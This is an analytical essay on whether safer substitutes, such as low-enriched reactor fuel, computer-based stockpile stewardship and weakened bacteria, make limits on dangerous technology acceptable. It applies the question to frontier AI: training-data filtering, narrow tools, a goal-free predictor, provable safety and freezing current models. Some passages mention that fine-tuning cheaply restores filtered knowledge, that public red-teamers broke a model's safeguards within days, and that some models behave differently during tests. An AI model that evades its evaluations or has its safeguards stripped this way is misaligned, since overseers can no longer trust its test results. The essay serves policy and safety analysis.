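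There are good reasons to expect the gap to widen in this way. A mine costs little and works without a soldier watching it, so an army can lay huge numbers along a front. The replacements need operators, sensors and communications, and the National Research Council warned that relying on an operator creates new vulnerabilities. A few such systems may protect a base as well as a minefield would, but Finland was worried about defending hundreds of kilometres against a large army.

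Finland hasn't used its replacements in a war, so its withdrawal doesn't show that they failed. It left the mine treaty even though it had gained another kind of protection by joining NATO in 2023. Politics may have mattered too. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all sent their formal notices within eight weeks of each other in summer 2025, which suggests that they were coordinating and wanted to send Russia a message. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Poland followed in February 2026. Lithuania and Poland also plan to make mines. Norway, which also borders Russia, said in 2025 that it would stay in the treaty.

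At the treaty members' meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. Others said no military benefit could justify the harm to civilians. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor (2025), warned that clearing mined land and helping the victims can take decades and enormous resources. Abramson calls the withdrawals the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, but the great majority of the convention's 166 members before the withdrawals remain in it.

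The mine ban treaty's exit rules gave the countries near Russia a reason to act early. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but not while it is fighting a war, so a government that doubted its substitutes for mines would hold up in an invasion had to leave before one began. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this. The United Nations reported signs that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025.

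## Has a safer version of a dangerous technology ever made controls acceptable?

Finland replaced its mines with different equipment, but sometimes the substitute is a less dangerous form of the same technology, as a guarded AI model would be for an unguarded one. Many research reactors have switched to uranium that can't be used in a bomb. The American weapons laboratories accepted an end to nuclear tests in return for computers and laboratory experiments, and biologists resumed gene-splicing with bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. The safer version helped in all three cases, but only the reactor fuel proved both easy to check and good enough for most users.

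### Reactor fuel that can't make a bomb

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Under American law, uranium is highly enriched (HEU) at 20% uranium-235 or more and low-enriched (LEU) below that, according to the text reproduced in the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016).

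In a bomb, the chain reaction has to multiply before the explosion blows the uranium apart. Each atom that splits releases fast neutrons, which in weapon-grade uranium soon split other uranium-235 atoms. In low-enriched uranium (LEU), most of them meet uranium-238, which usually slows or absorbs them without splitting. A bare sphere of 93% enriched uranium can sustain a chain reaction at about 50 kilograms. At 20% enrichment it would take about 800 kilograms, and the reaction would grow too slowly for a practical weapon. LEU works in a reactor because a reactor needs only a steady reaction and can use water to slow the neutrons, which makes them split uranium-235 much more readily.

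The 20% line is a convention, since uranium's physical properties don't change suddenly there. A thief can't do much with LEU, but a state with its own centrifuges could enrich it further, and enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, so their users want an intense neutron source in a small core, which highly enriched uranium (HEU) provides. Replacing uranium enriched to 93% with uranium enriched to 19.75% in the same fuel plate would remove almost four-fifths of the uranium-235. To restore it without enlarging the core, engineers have to pack 4.7 times as much uranium into the same space.

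Engineers managed this by changing the chemical form of the uranium. In 1988, American regulators approved a compound of uranium and silicon that allows 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, which is dense enough for most research reactors. The additional uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons, so a converted reactor needs slightly more uranium-235 than before and may lose a few per cent of its neutron intensity.

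The United States began its conversion programme in 1978. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) records that 88 of the 200 HEU-fuelled research reactors the government had identified had converted or shut down by the time of its budget request for 2015. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme, later raised the count to 104 reactors and five isotope plants in *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*. After converting a reactor at Kyoto University, NNSA put the total at 111.

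These totals overstate what the new fuel achieved, because they include reactors that closed. Physics Today's *reactor conversions need time not more money*, written before March 2018, counts 68 reactors that had converted. Some of the others may have closed because they were old or nobody needed them, in which case LEU did not make it easier to give up HEU.

The reactors that still use HEU are mostly the hardest to convert. Six are American high-performance reactors whose compact cores need a denser fuel than the silicon compound. The planned replacement is a uranium alloy with 10% molybdenum, which holds about 15 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. NNSA slides published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe another four years of irradiation to demonstrate it. *Physics Today* gave 2032 as the conversion date for the last of the six, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

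Physics Today also listed Belgium's BR2 and the reactor at the Institut Laue-Langevin in France as the only foreign reactors still running on American HEU. Russia has many HEU-fuelled reactors. *Advances in IGR Reactor Conversion Program* (2026), from Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center, reports that engineers are still testing experimental fuel for the country's IGR reactor. After almost half a century of work, LEU is a good substitute for HEU in ordinary research reactors, but not yet in every reactor with unusual needs.

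### Making exports depend on a substitute

In 1992 Congress put pressure on foreign reactor operators to convert. Charles Schumer, then a congressman from New York, sponsored section 903 of that year's Energy Policy Act, whose text appears in Argonne National Laboratory's *"Schumer Amendment" to the Energy Policy Act of 1992*. It allows the United States to export HEU as fuel for a research reactor, or as a target for making isotopes, only under three conditions set out in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2160d*:

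1. No fuel or target with lower enrichment can be used in that reactor.
2. The recipient has promised to switch whenever one can.
3. The US government is actively developing one for that reactor.

The law also defines when an LEU fuel "can be used". The American conversion programme must have approved it, and it must allow the large majority of the reactor's experiments and isotope production to continue without a large percentage increase in operating costs. A small loss of performance therefore doesn't entitle an operator to keep HEU. This is close to an ordinary definition of a substitute, since it covers both usefulness and price.

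The Schumer Amendment relies less on users for evidence than the methyl bromide exemptions did. An operator seeking American HEU has to accept the conversion programme's judgment, and the exporting government has to work on a replacement. American research on denser fuels lapsed around 1990 and resumed in 1996. The timing is consistent with the third condition having had an effect, although the delay of more than three years suggests that the law wasn't the only cause.

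An export rule is much weaker when buyers can get the restricted material elsewhere. The FRM II reactor near Munich, designed to use highly enriched uranium despite American objections, started up in 2004 with Russian fuel.

Congress found hospitals a harder case than physicists. Molybdenum-99 decays into technetium-99m, which doctors use to image hearts, bones and other organs. Producers made most of it by irradiating small targets of highly enriched uranium and extracting the molybdenum. Half of any supply decays in about 66 hours, so nobody can stockpile it, and a gap in production soon leads to cancelled scans.

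In 2005 Congress relaxed the Schumer Amendment so that exports of highly enriched uranium (HEU) to certain countries could continue for isotope production. It also asked the National Academy of Sciences whether producers could use low-enriched uranium instead. *Senate Report 111-120* cites the Academy's 2009 finding that the supply of isotopes made without HEU was still too small for American needs. The Academy saw no technical reason why producers could not switch, so the obstacle was building enough capacity.

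The American Medical Isotopes Production Act, enacted on 2 January 2013, gave them time to do that. As a notice in the Federal Register (2020) explains, the law would stop HEU exports for isotope production after seven years, but only if the secretaries of energy and health jointly certified that molybdenum-99 made without HEU could meet American patients' needs, and that exporting more American HEU wasn't necessary to meet them. If supply was short when the seven years ended, the energy secretary could extend the exports by up to six years in total.

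In January 2020 the government judged supply insufficient and extended the exports for up to two years. In December 2021 the two secretaries issued the certification, which appears in NNSA's *Exports of U.S.-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) for Medical Isotope Production* (2021). That brought the export ban into force, as World Nuclear News' *Isotope supplies allow USA to stop HEU exports* reported.

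Here the substitute did come before the ban, because the law required it to. But producers had known since 2013 that the ban was likely, and Congress funded isotope production projects without specifying which technology they should use. From 2013 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, also paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without HEU. These measures make it hard to say how much of the new supply would have appeared without the law. Government officials also decided whether there was enough supply, rather than the isotope producers, who might have gained from declaring a shortage.

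### Giving up explosions for computers

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the first treaty against nuclear tests, left the nuclear powers a substitute. It prohibited explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. Moving tests underground removed most of the radioactive fallout that people were protesting. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, recounts that the nuclear powers went on testing underground to develop new weapons. The United States carried out more explosions after the treaty than before it.

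The treaty was easier to accept because it still allowed underground tests, which the negotiators' laboratories wanted to keep. The negotiators also left these tests out because they were the hardest to check. Small underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance, and the Americans and Soviets couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

Three decades later the United States gave up underground tests too. It has held none since September 1992, and Congress imposed a moratorium the following month. In late 1993 President Clinton ordered the laboratories to develop a replacement for testing, science-based stockpile stewardship. Testing therefore stopped before the substitute existed, although the country already had many tested weapons and records from more than a thousand explosions.

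Under stewardship, technicians take apart a sample of warheads each year and look for signs of ageing. A scientist quoted in *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999) compared these inspections to medical check-ups. Scientists then use computer simulations to estimate whether any defects would affect the explosion, and check the simulations against old test records and new experiments. Some of these experiments use X-ray machines to record a mock warhead imploding. Others, called subcritical tests, use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

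This substitute can help to keep a known design working, but it gives much less assurance about a new one than test explosions did. Supporters of a test ban saw this as an advantage because they wanted to slow the development of new weapons, while some opponents saw it as a reason to reject the ban.

In August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. His adviser Robert Bell said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995) that all the government's agencies agreed the country would not need tests once stewardship was fully running, in about ten years. They had disagreed only about what to do if a weapon essential to deterrence developed a fundamental defect before then. The Defense Department wanted the treaty to permit explosions of up to 500 tons in that case,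 compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb.

Clinton thought other countries were very unlikely to accept a 500-ton allowance. He instead attached six conditions, which officials called safeguards, to American membership. Two required the government to run the stewardship programme and maintain the laboratories and their scientific staff. Two called for better monitoring of tests and better intelligence on other countries' nuclear weapons. Under the last two, the United States would maintain the basic ability to test, and the president would be prepared to leave the treaty to resume testing if officials could no longer certify an essential weapon as safe and reliable.

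Because the United States could leave the treaty if stewardship failed, the Defense Department could accept the treaty in 1995 without first proving that this unfinished substitute would work in 2005. The right to leave also meant that other countries had to rely on an American promise, which the laboratories and their advisers could help to end.

Simulation was less useful to countries that had fewer past tests to check it against. Bell confirmed that the United States had offered to share its simulations with France, but President Jacques Chirac had called his decision to hold another series of tests irrevocable. French officials said that some of the tests would provide data for simulation. France finished the series in January 1996 and signed the treaty that September. India and Pakistan, which had far less data, did not sign and tested weapons in 1998.

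President Clinton was the first leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty when it opened for signature in September 1996. The Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 of the 67 votes needed for approval and 51 against. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the hearings concentrated on whether the United States could detect cheating and whether stockpile stewardship could replace nuclear tests.

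The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, said he was confident in the programme, which then cost $4.5 billion a year. The heads of the three weapons laboratories told senators that they were entering "uncharted waters" and could not guarantee success. They still supported the treaty, provided Congress fully funded stewardship and the Senate adopted the six safeguards. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, objected that the programme wouldn't be fully operational for another ten years, while the ban would last for ever. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Speech*, Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Republican from Texas, similarly objected that the new diagnostic tools were "still unbuilt and unproven".

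Doubts about stewardship as a substitute for testing therefore gave senators a serious reason to vote no, but it is hard to tell how many votes those doubts changed. The debate was hurried, the vote split largely along party lines, and 62 senators had said they would prefer to postpone the vote. George W. Bush, then running for president, opposed the treaty but supported the moratorium. His position suggests that some politicians trusted stewardship enough to stop testing, provided that the country could resume testing without breaking a treaty.

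The moratorium has lasted much longer than the dispute over ratifying the treaty suggested it would. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, updated in September 2026, reports that the treaty has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, and that only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. But the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. Eight of them have not, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

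In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the armed forces to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any plans to resume, and by late September 2026 the United States had held no explosive test. Russia says it also still observes its moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026) from the Russian state outlet RT. Nobody had shown that stewardship had failed. Trump was responding to alleged testing by Russia and China, and even a good substitute can't remove a government's fear that its rivals are using the original technology.

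### Bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some feared that a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments until they knew more about the danger.

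About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Sealed cabinets and filtered air would keep bacteria in the laboratory, and for riskier experiments scientists would also use bacteria that couldn't survive outside it. They still wanted to defer the riskiest experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

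Participants at Asilomar were relying on the credible prospect of a suitably weakened bacterium, which nobody there yet had, much as the ozone negotiators later relied on candidate chemicals. In guidelines issued in June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set the standard that no more than one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria could survive or pass on the inserted DNA under natural conditions.

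Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, began with K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. His team added mutations that made it depend on diaminopimelic acid, a building block of its cell wall that is scarce in the gut. Without the acid, a growing cell bursts. Other mutations made the strain need thymidine to copy its DNA, die on contact with bile, and become more sensitive to ultraviolet light. The team also reduced its ability to exchange DNA with other bacteria.

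The first attempts failed because some cells survived without the cell-wall ingredient by producing a slimy coating that held them together. The team had to remove their ability to make this coating. Curtiss had expected to finish within weeks, but the work took more than a year. The team tested the strain by withholding its nutrients, exposing it to unfavourable conditions and feeding it to rats, and found that it did not survive passage through the gut. The NIH certified the strain in December 1976. Curtiss named it χ1776 (chi 1776) after the year of American independence, 200 years earlier.

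The strain worked, but it was hard to use. It grew slowly, needed special nutrients and could die from traces of detergent on laboratory glassware. Scientists still much preferred it to waiting, and they used it for some important early work, including copying the rat insulin gene in 1977 and getting bacteria to make a precursor of insulin the following year.

Further studies suggested that ordinary K-12 also survived poorly in the gut, and that tumour-virus DNA carried in bacteria was much less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s scientists could do most gene-copying experiments in ordinary laboratory strains. They went back to those strains because they now thought the danger was too small to justify the inconvenience of χ1776.

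The strain was therefore useful mainly as a temporary measure that let work resume under rules cautious scientists could support while they gathered evidence about the danger. The case is weaker evidence about treaties than the other two, because scientists and a funding agency made the decision and no government had to trust a military rival. The scientists' findings were also reassuring. If the findings had shown that the danger was real, many more biologists would have had to put up with χ1776, and they might have pressed harder for exceptions.

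### What outsiders could check, and who paid

The three substitutes differ in how easily an outsider could confirm that someone was using the safer version.

| Safer version | What an outsider can check | What is harder to check | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEU fuel | The share of uranium-235 in the fuel | Whether a state is enriching uranium elsewhere | The US government for much of the research and technical help; operators for part of the disruption |
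| Stockpile stewardship | Whether a sizeable explosion has taken place | Whether a small underground experiment released nuclear energy | Each nuclear state for its own programme |
| χ1776 | Whether the bacteria die without their special nutrients | Which bacteria a laboratory used last month | Public research funds for development; scientists in lost time |

Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a known energy, so an inspector with a detector can measure the enrichment of fresh fuel without understanding everything the reactor does. Both sides can then compare the result with the 20% limit. An operator also can't turn LEU back into HEU by changing how the reactor runs. Going back to HEU would require an enrichment plant or a new supply from one of the few countries that make it.

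χ1776 was almost as easy to identify. A technician could spread a sample on a plate without diaminopimelic acid and see whether anything grew. But the test applied only to that sample, and laboratories had plenty of ordinary *E. coli*. In early 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the insulin gene using a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one, but the public learned of the breach only when a journalist reported it months later.

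Stewardship is the hardest of the three to verify because countries can conduct permitted and forbidden experiments in the same kind of place. A subcritical test and a very small nuclear explosion can both take place in an underground chamber at an old test site, and distant instruments would record little of either. This similarity is central to the current dispute. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the group's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the available seismic data inconclusive.

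The treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once it is in force. Kimball's group, which supports the treaty, wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. In October, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration had been seeking such visits with China. A week earlier, the NNSA had set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). The United States had proposed the complete ban even though, as Clinton acknowledged in 1995, existing monitoring couldn't reliably detect very small tests.

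Who paid for the switch depended more on who feared the danger than on who used the technology. The United States worried that terrorists or hostile governments might obtain HEU from a foreign reactor, so it helped operators in other countries give it up. NNSA's *Research Reactor Conversion* describes help with feasibility studies, safety analyses and buying LEU fuel. In the joining condition, this help counts as a payment, s, and also lowers the operator's cost, c. The Multilateral Fund gave similar help to factories in developing countries that gave up CFCs.

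Stewardship had no comparable international fund. The United States paid for its own programme and offered some technical help to France, an ally. Paying for a rival's programme would have helped it keep its nuclear weapons reliable, and few American politicians would have supported that. Reactor conversion didn't raise that problem, because the United States lost nothing when another country's scientists had a good LEU reactor.

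Sustained funding mattered more than total cost. Developing χ1776 took one main laboratory and modest public funds, and the strain needed to be useful for only a few years. Fuel researchers have relied on funding since 1978, with a gap around 1990, and still haven't finished the alloy for the most demanding reactors. Stockpile stewardship has no end date because warheads keep aging, so the laboratory directors made their support for the test ban conditional on full and sustained funding, which no Congress can guarantee that later ones will provide.

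## Can a differently built AI model replace the most capable ones?

Low-enriched uranium could replace bomb-grade fuel in ordinary research reactors because it did nearly the same job and inspectors could measure the difference between the two fuels. No alternative AI model yet meets both conditions. Developers can already leave dangerous material out of training data, and many narrow AI systems are in use. AI without goals of its own and general AI with mathematical safety guarantees are still research projects. Existing models are the easiest substitute to supply, but a state that limits itself to them gives up more each time a better model becomes possible.

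### Training without the dangerous material

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its pre-training text. Safeguards that developers add afterwards tend to suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it, and a little further training (fine-tuning) can bring it back. Open-weight models are especially vulnerable to this. If developers removed dangerous material from the text before pre-training, the model should have no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to restore.

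O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). As a stand-in for weapons knowledge, they used the subjects in a public test called WMDP-Bio, such as virology and genetic engineering.

Their filter searched every document for terms on a blocklist and flagged those with at least two. A small language model then separated risky biology from ordinary biology in the flagged documents. A stricter version skipped the language model and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the pre-training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

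The team had to fix the test first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on four-option questions. On a version that scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguard the team tested. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke the other safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

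Filtering has limits even in these experiments. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, it could use the passage, so a model with web search might find what its training left out. They point out that a person could run the same search without the model. A second safeguard stopped the model from using the passage, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, so it does little to address the fear that a model will pursue goals nobody intended.

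The cost of undoing a filter depends mostly on whether someone already has the right data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. But the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous text might be harder to assemble.

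For proteins, the data are much easier to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. This made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but left them about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which come from a public database, restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model.

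| Study | What the developers removed | Largest model | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial for up to 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Undone for about $80 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | 13 times the retraining that a leading removal method withstood |
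| Roland and colleagues | Virology, hacking, nuclear physics and a programming language | 5 billion | Similar to filtering, but tested on only about 0.5 million tokens |

The other two studies in the table suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the compute. The finer filter made the model slightly worse at biology but did not affect its performance in other subjects.

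*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different cost. A vaccine laboratory needs the virology that a filter removes, but training a separate model for every kind of customer would be far too expensive. The method adds small modules to the network and directs most of what the network learns from papers on a subject, such as virology, into one of them. The developer can then switch that module off for the public and leave it on for the laboratory. One training run produced five versions at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models.

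Mislabelled documents weaken any filter, but *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related method steers even unlabelled biology text mostly into the removable part of the model. *DETER* (2026) found that, in a small model, combining filtering with training against a subject made the subject harder to relearn.

Filtering is the most mature of these approaches, and developers already use it in some released models. For biology, a filtered model is nearly a good substitute, because filtering is cheap and most users would never notice the missing knowledge. Hacking is probably harder to remove, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The cybersecurity material that Roland and colleagues isolated came from academic papers, so their result doesn't show that a model can lose the ability to attack software and still program well.

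### Narrow tools instead of general agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes a broader restriction, arguing that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality across tasks, and autonomy (the ability to act without supervision). Developers could still build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins may far outperform any chemist, but it does one job and takes no actions. A self-driving car acts by itself but can't write software.

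Many such tools already work, and Maiwald and colleagues credit specialised models with driving rapid advances in biotechnology. A health ministry that wants new medicines might therefore lose fairly little by forgoing the most capable models. But narrow systems aren't necessarily safe. The same researchers warn that protein models could help someone design a dangerous virus, and these models are small, cheap to alter and usually open-weight.

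The larger problem is that narrow tools replace a general model only one task at a time. A company that uses one AI agent to research a market, write the software and prepare the advertisements would instead need several tools, and people to pass work between them. Much of the commercial value of frontier AI now comes from not needing those people. Tool AI gives up this value by design, so it passes the "most of the benefit" test for some scientific uses but fails it for a lot of office work.

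A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer can write software that repeatedly prompts a model that only answers questions for the next step, carries out the answer and feeds back the result. This produces an agent without changing the model. A treaty that allowed capable general-purpose tools but banned agents would therefore need to control this software as well, which is much easier to copy and hide than a large training run.

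### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, wants to keep the intelligence and generality of the most capable models but remove their goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build one.

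The design starts from a worry about how companies train models now. Imitating human writing may teach a model human drives, such as self-preservation, and rewarding answers that people like may teach it to manipulate them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a different process:

1. Software rewrites the training text so that most statements become reports of what somebody said. "The vaccine is safe" becomes "this author wrote that the vaccine is safe", and whether it is safe becomes a separate question.
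2. A predictor learns to estimate the probability that statements are true, given all this evidence. Training never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers.
3. Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It first asks the predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

The mathematical argument puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. Suppose we group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

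Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a catastrophe would require many coordinated false answers, which random error is very unlikely to produce. They expect C to be modest because training gives no reward for affecting the world. A sceptic would probably dispute the estimate of C. If the best predictors tend to develop goals internally, rewarding good prediction also favours predictors with goals, and C could be very large. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an accidental correlation that has to stay small, but they assume that training will keep it small and do not prove it.

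The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that use the predictor as a component. It gives requirements for the software that rewrites the text, but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

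LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). So two governments are paying for a possible substitute without having agreed to any limit on frontier AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

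Those products are meant to monitor other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that look too dangerous. Scientist AI would then be a safeguard for frontier models and would give nobody a reason to stop building them. It could replace them in some research, since a good predictor could suggest hypotheses and estimate which experiments are worth running. LawZero says that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that proves right, many buyers also want an agent that can complete tasks, and LawZero is still researching how to build agents on top of its predictor.

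### Proofs of safety

Engineers sometimes prove mathematically that a piece of software can't do certain things. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes how this might work for AI. Developers would need a model of the world the AI acts in, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will avoid those outcomes, or at least that the probability of failure is below some limit.

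The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach. Its goal is a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system control something like a power grid only after checking that the AI's plans meet agreed safety limits. The programme supports research on the parts of such a gatekeeper, and no developer has yet used the method to certify a frontier model.

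Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers making proofs of this kind a relaxation condition, a stated test that would loosen a limit once met. The proofs would have to cover a class of AI systems that could deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones, which is nearly the definition of a substitute. But Finke observes that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as intractable.

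That pessimism may be partly out of date, because AI systems became much better at writing computer-checked proofs in 2026. Finding the proof may no longer be the hardest step. But somebody still has to specify precisely what the AI must not do and describe the world accurately enough for the proof to apply to it. Engineers can write down safe ranges for a power grid's voltage and frequency, but nobody has a formula that separates harmful help from useful help for an assistant that answers any question from any user. The first AI systems with strong guarantees will therefore probably be narrow.

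### Keeping today's models

The simplest substitute is the models that already exist. States could keep using them and agree not to train stronger ones, which is roughly what MIRI's draft treaty proposes. These models work, companies have built products around them, and no one has to wait for new research such as LawZero's. A state would give up whatever stronger models could have done that current ones can't.

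The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how quickly that difference can grow. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 in a paper of the same name. It gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

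| Best model a state kept | Projects done to a professional standard | Shortfall against Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% | 38.8 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | About 20 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | None yet |

A government that agreed in October 2025 to stop advancing its AI would have kept agents that failed at 39 out of 40 projects. It might reasonably have thought it was giving up little, since the technology didn't seem able to do this kind of work. Thirteen months later, keeping that promise would have meant going without a system that could do two projects in five. The frozen model would have been as good as before, but the models it was meant to replace would have improved. Finland's replacements for landmines became less appealing in a similar way.

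The index measures only one kind of work, and a project that AI can do may not be worth much. The gap also overstates what people must lose under a freeze, because they can get more out of an existing model by giving it better tools and instructions. How much more depends on how far the treaty restricts further training and research, both of which MIRI's draft would restrict.

If every country stopped, each would lose the benefits of the better model, but none would fall behind, because no rival would have it either. The growing gap matters more for whether states keep the agreement, because a state that cheats can gain more from a secret training run as chips and methods improve. Inspections or penalties that were enough in the first year may therefore be too weak by the fifth.

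A later freeze is more comfortable for states because they keep better models, but those models are also more dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed ceiling to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time a treaty takes effect. A freeze at today's level would remove most of the danger from superintelligence. It would do much less about biological weapons and cyberattacks, since companies already restrict current models because of those risks. Keeping these models safely would still require filtering or other safeguards.

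### What "verified safe" would require

Before accepting a safer model, a rival government would want to confirm for itself, without relying on the developer's word, that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability, that the copy in use is the one inspectors examined, and that nobody can easily restore the ability later. Low-enriched reactor fuel meets the equivalent requirements.

For AI, even the limit is hard to state. Under a rule of "no useful help with biological weapons", what counts as useful depends on who is asking and what they already know. O'Brien and colleagues used scores on an existing test as their target and acknowledge that real rules would leave grey areas for people to exploit.

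A more basic weakness of testing is that it can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but can't rule one out. If a tester can't get a model to explain how to make a weapon, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked badly. A uranium detector doesn't depend on skilful questioning. Some AI models also behave differently during tests, which nuclear fuel can't do. O'Brien and colleagues say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on a model's worst possible behaviour.

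Finke describes testers who spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's defences without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found such a method within five days.

Running more tests provides only limited assurance. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers is below one in 1,000. A service that answers a million questions a day could still give hundreds of harmful answers daily. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose questions at random.

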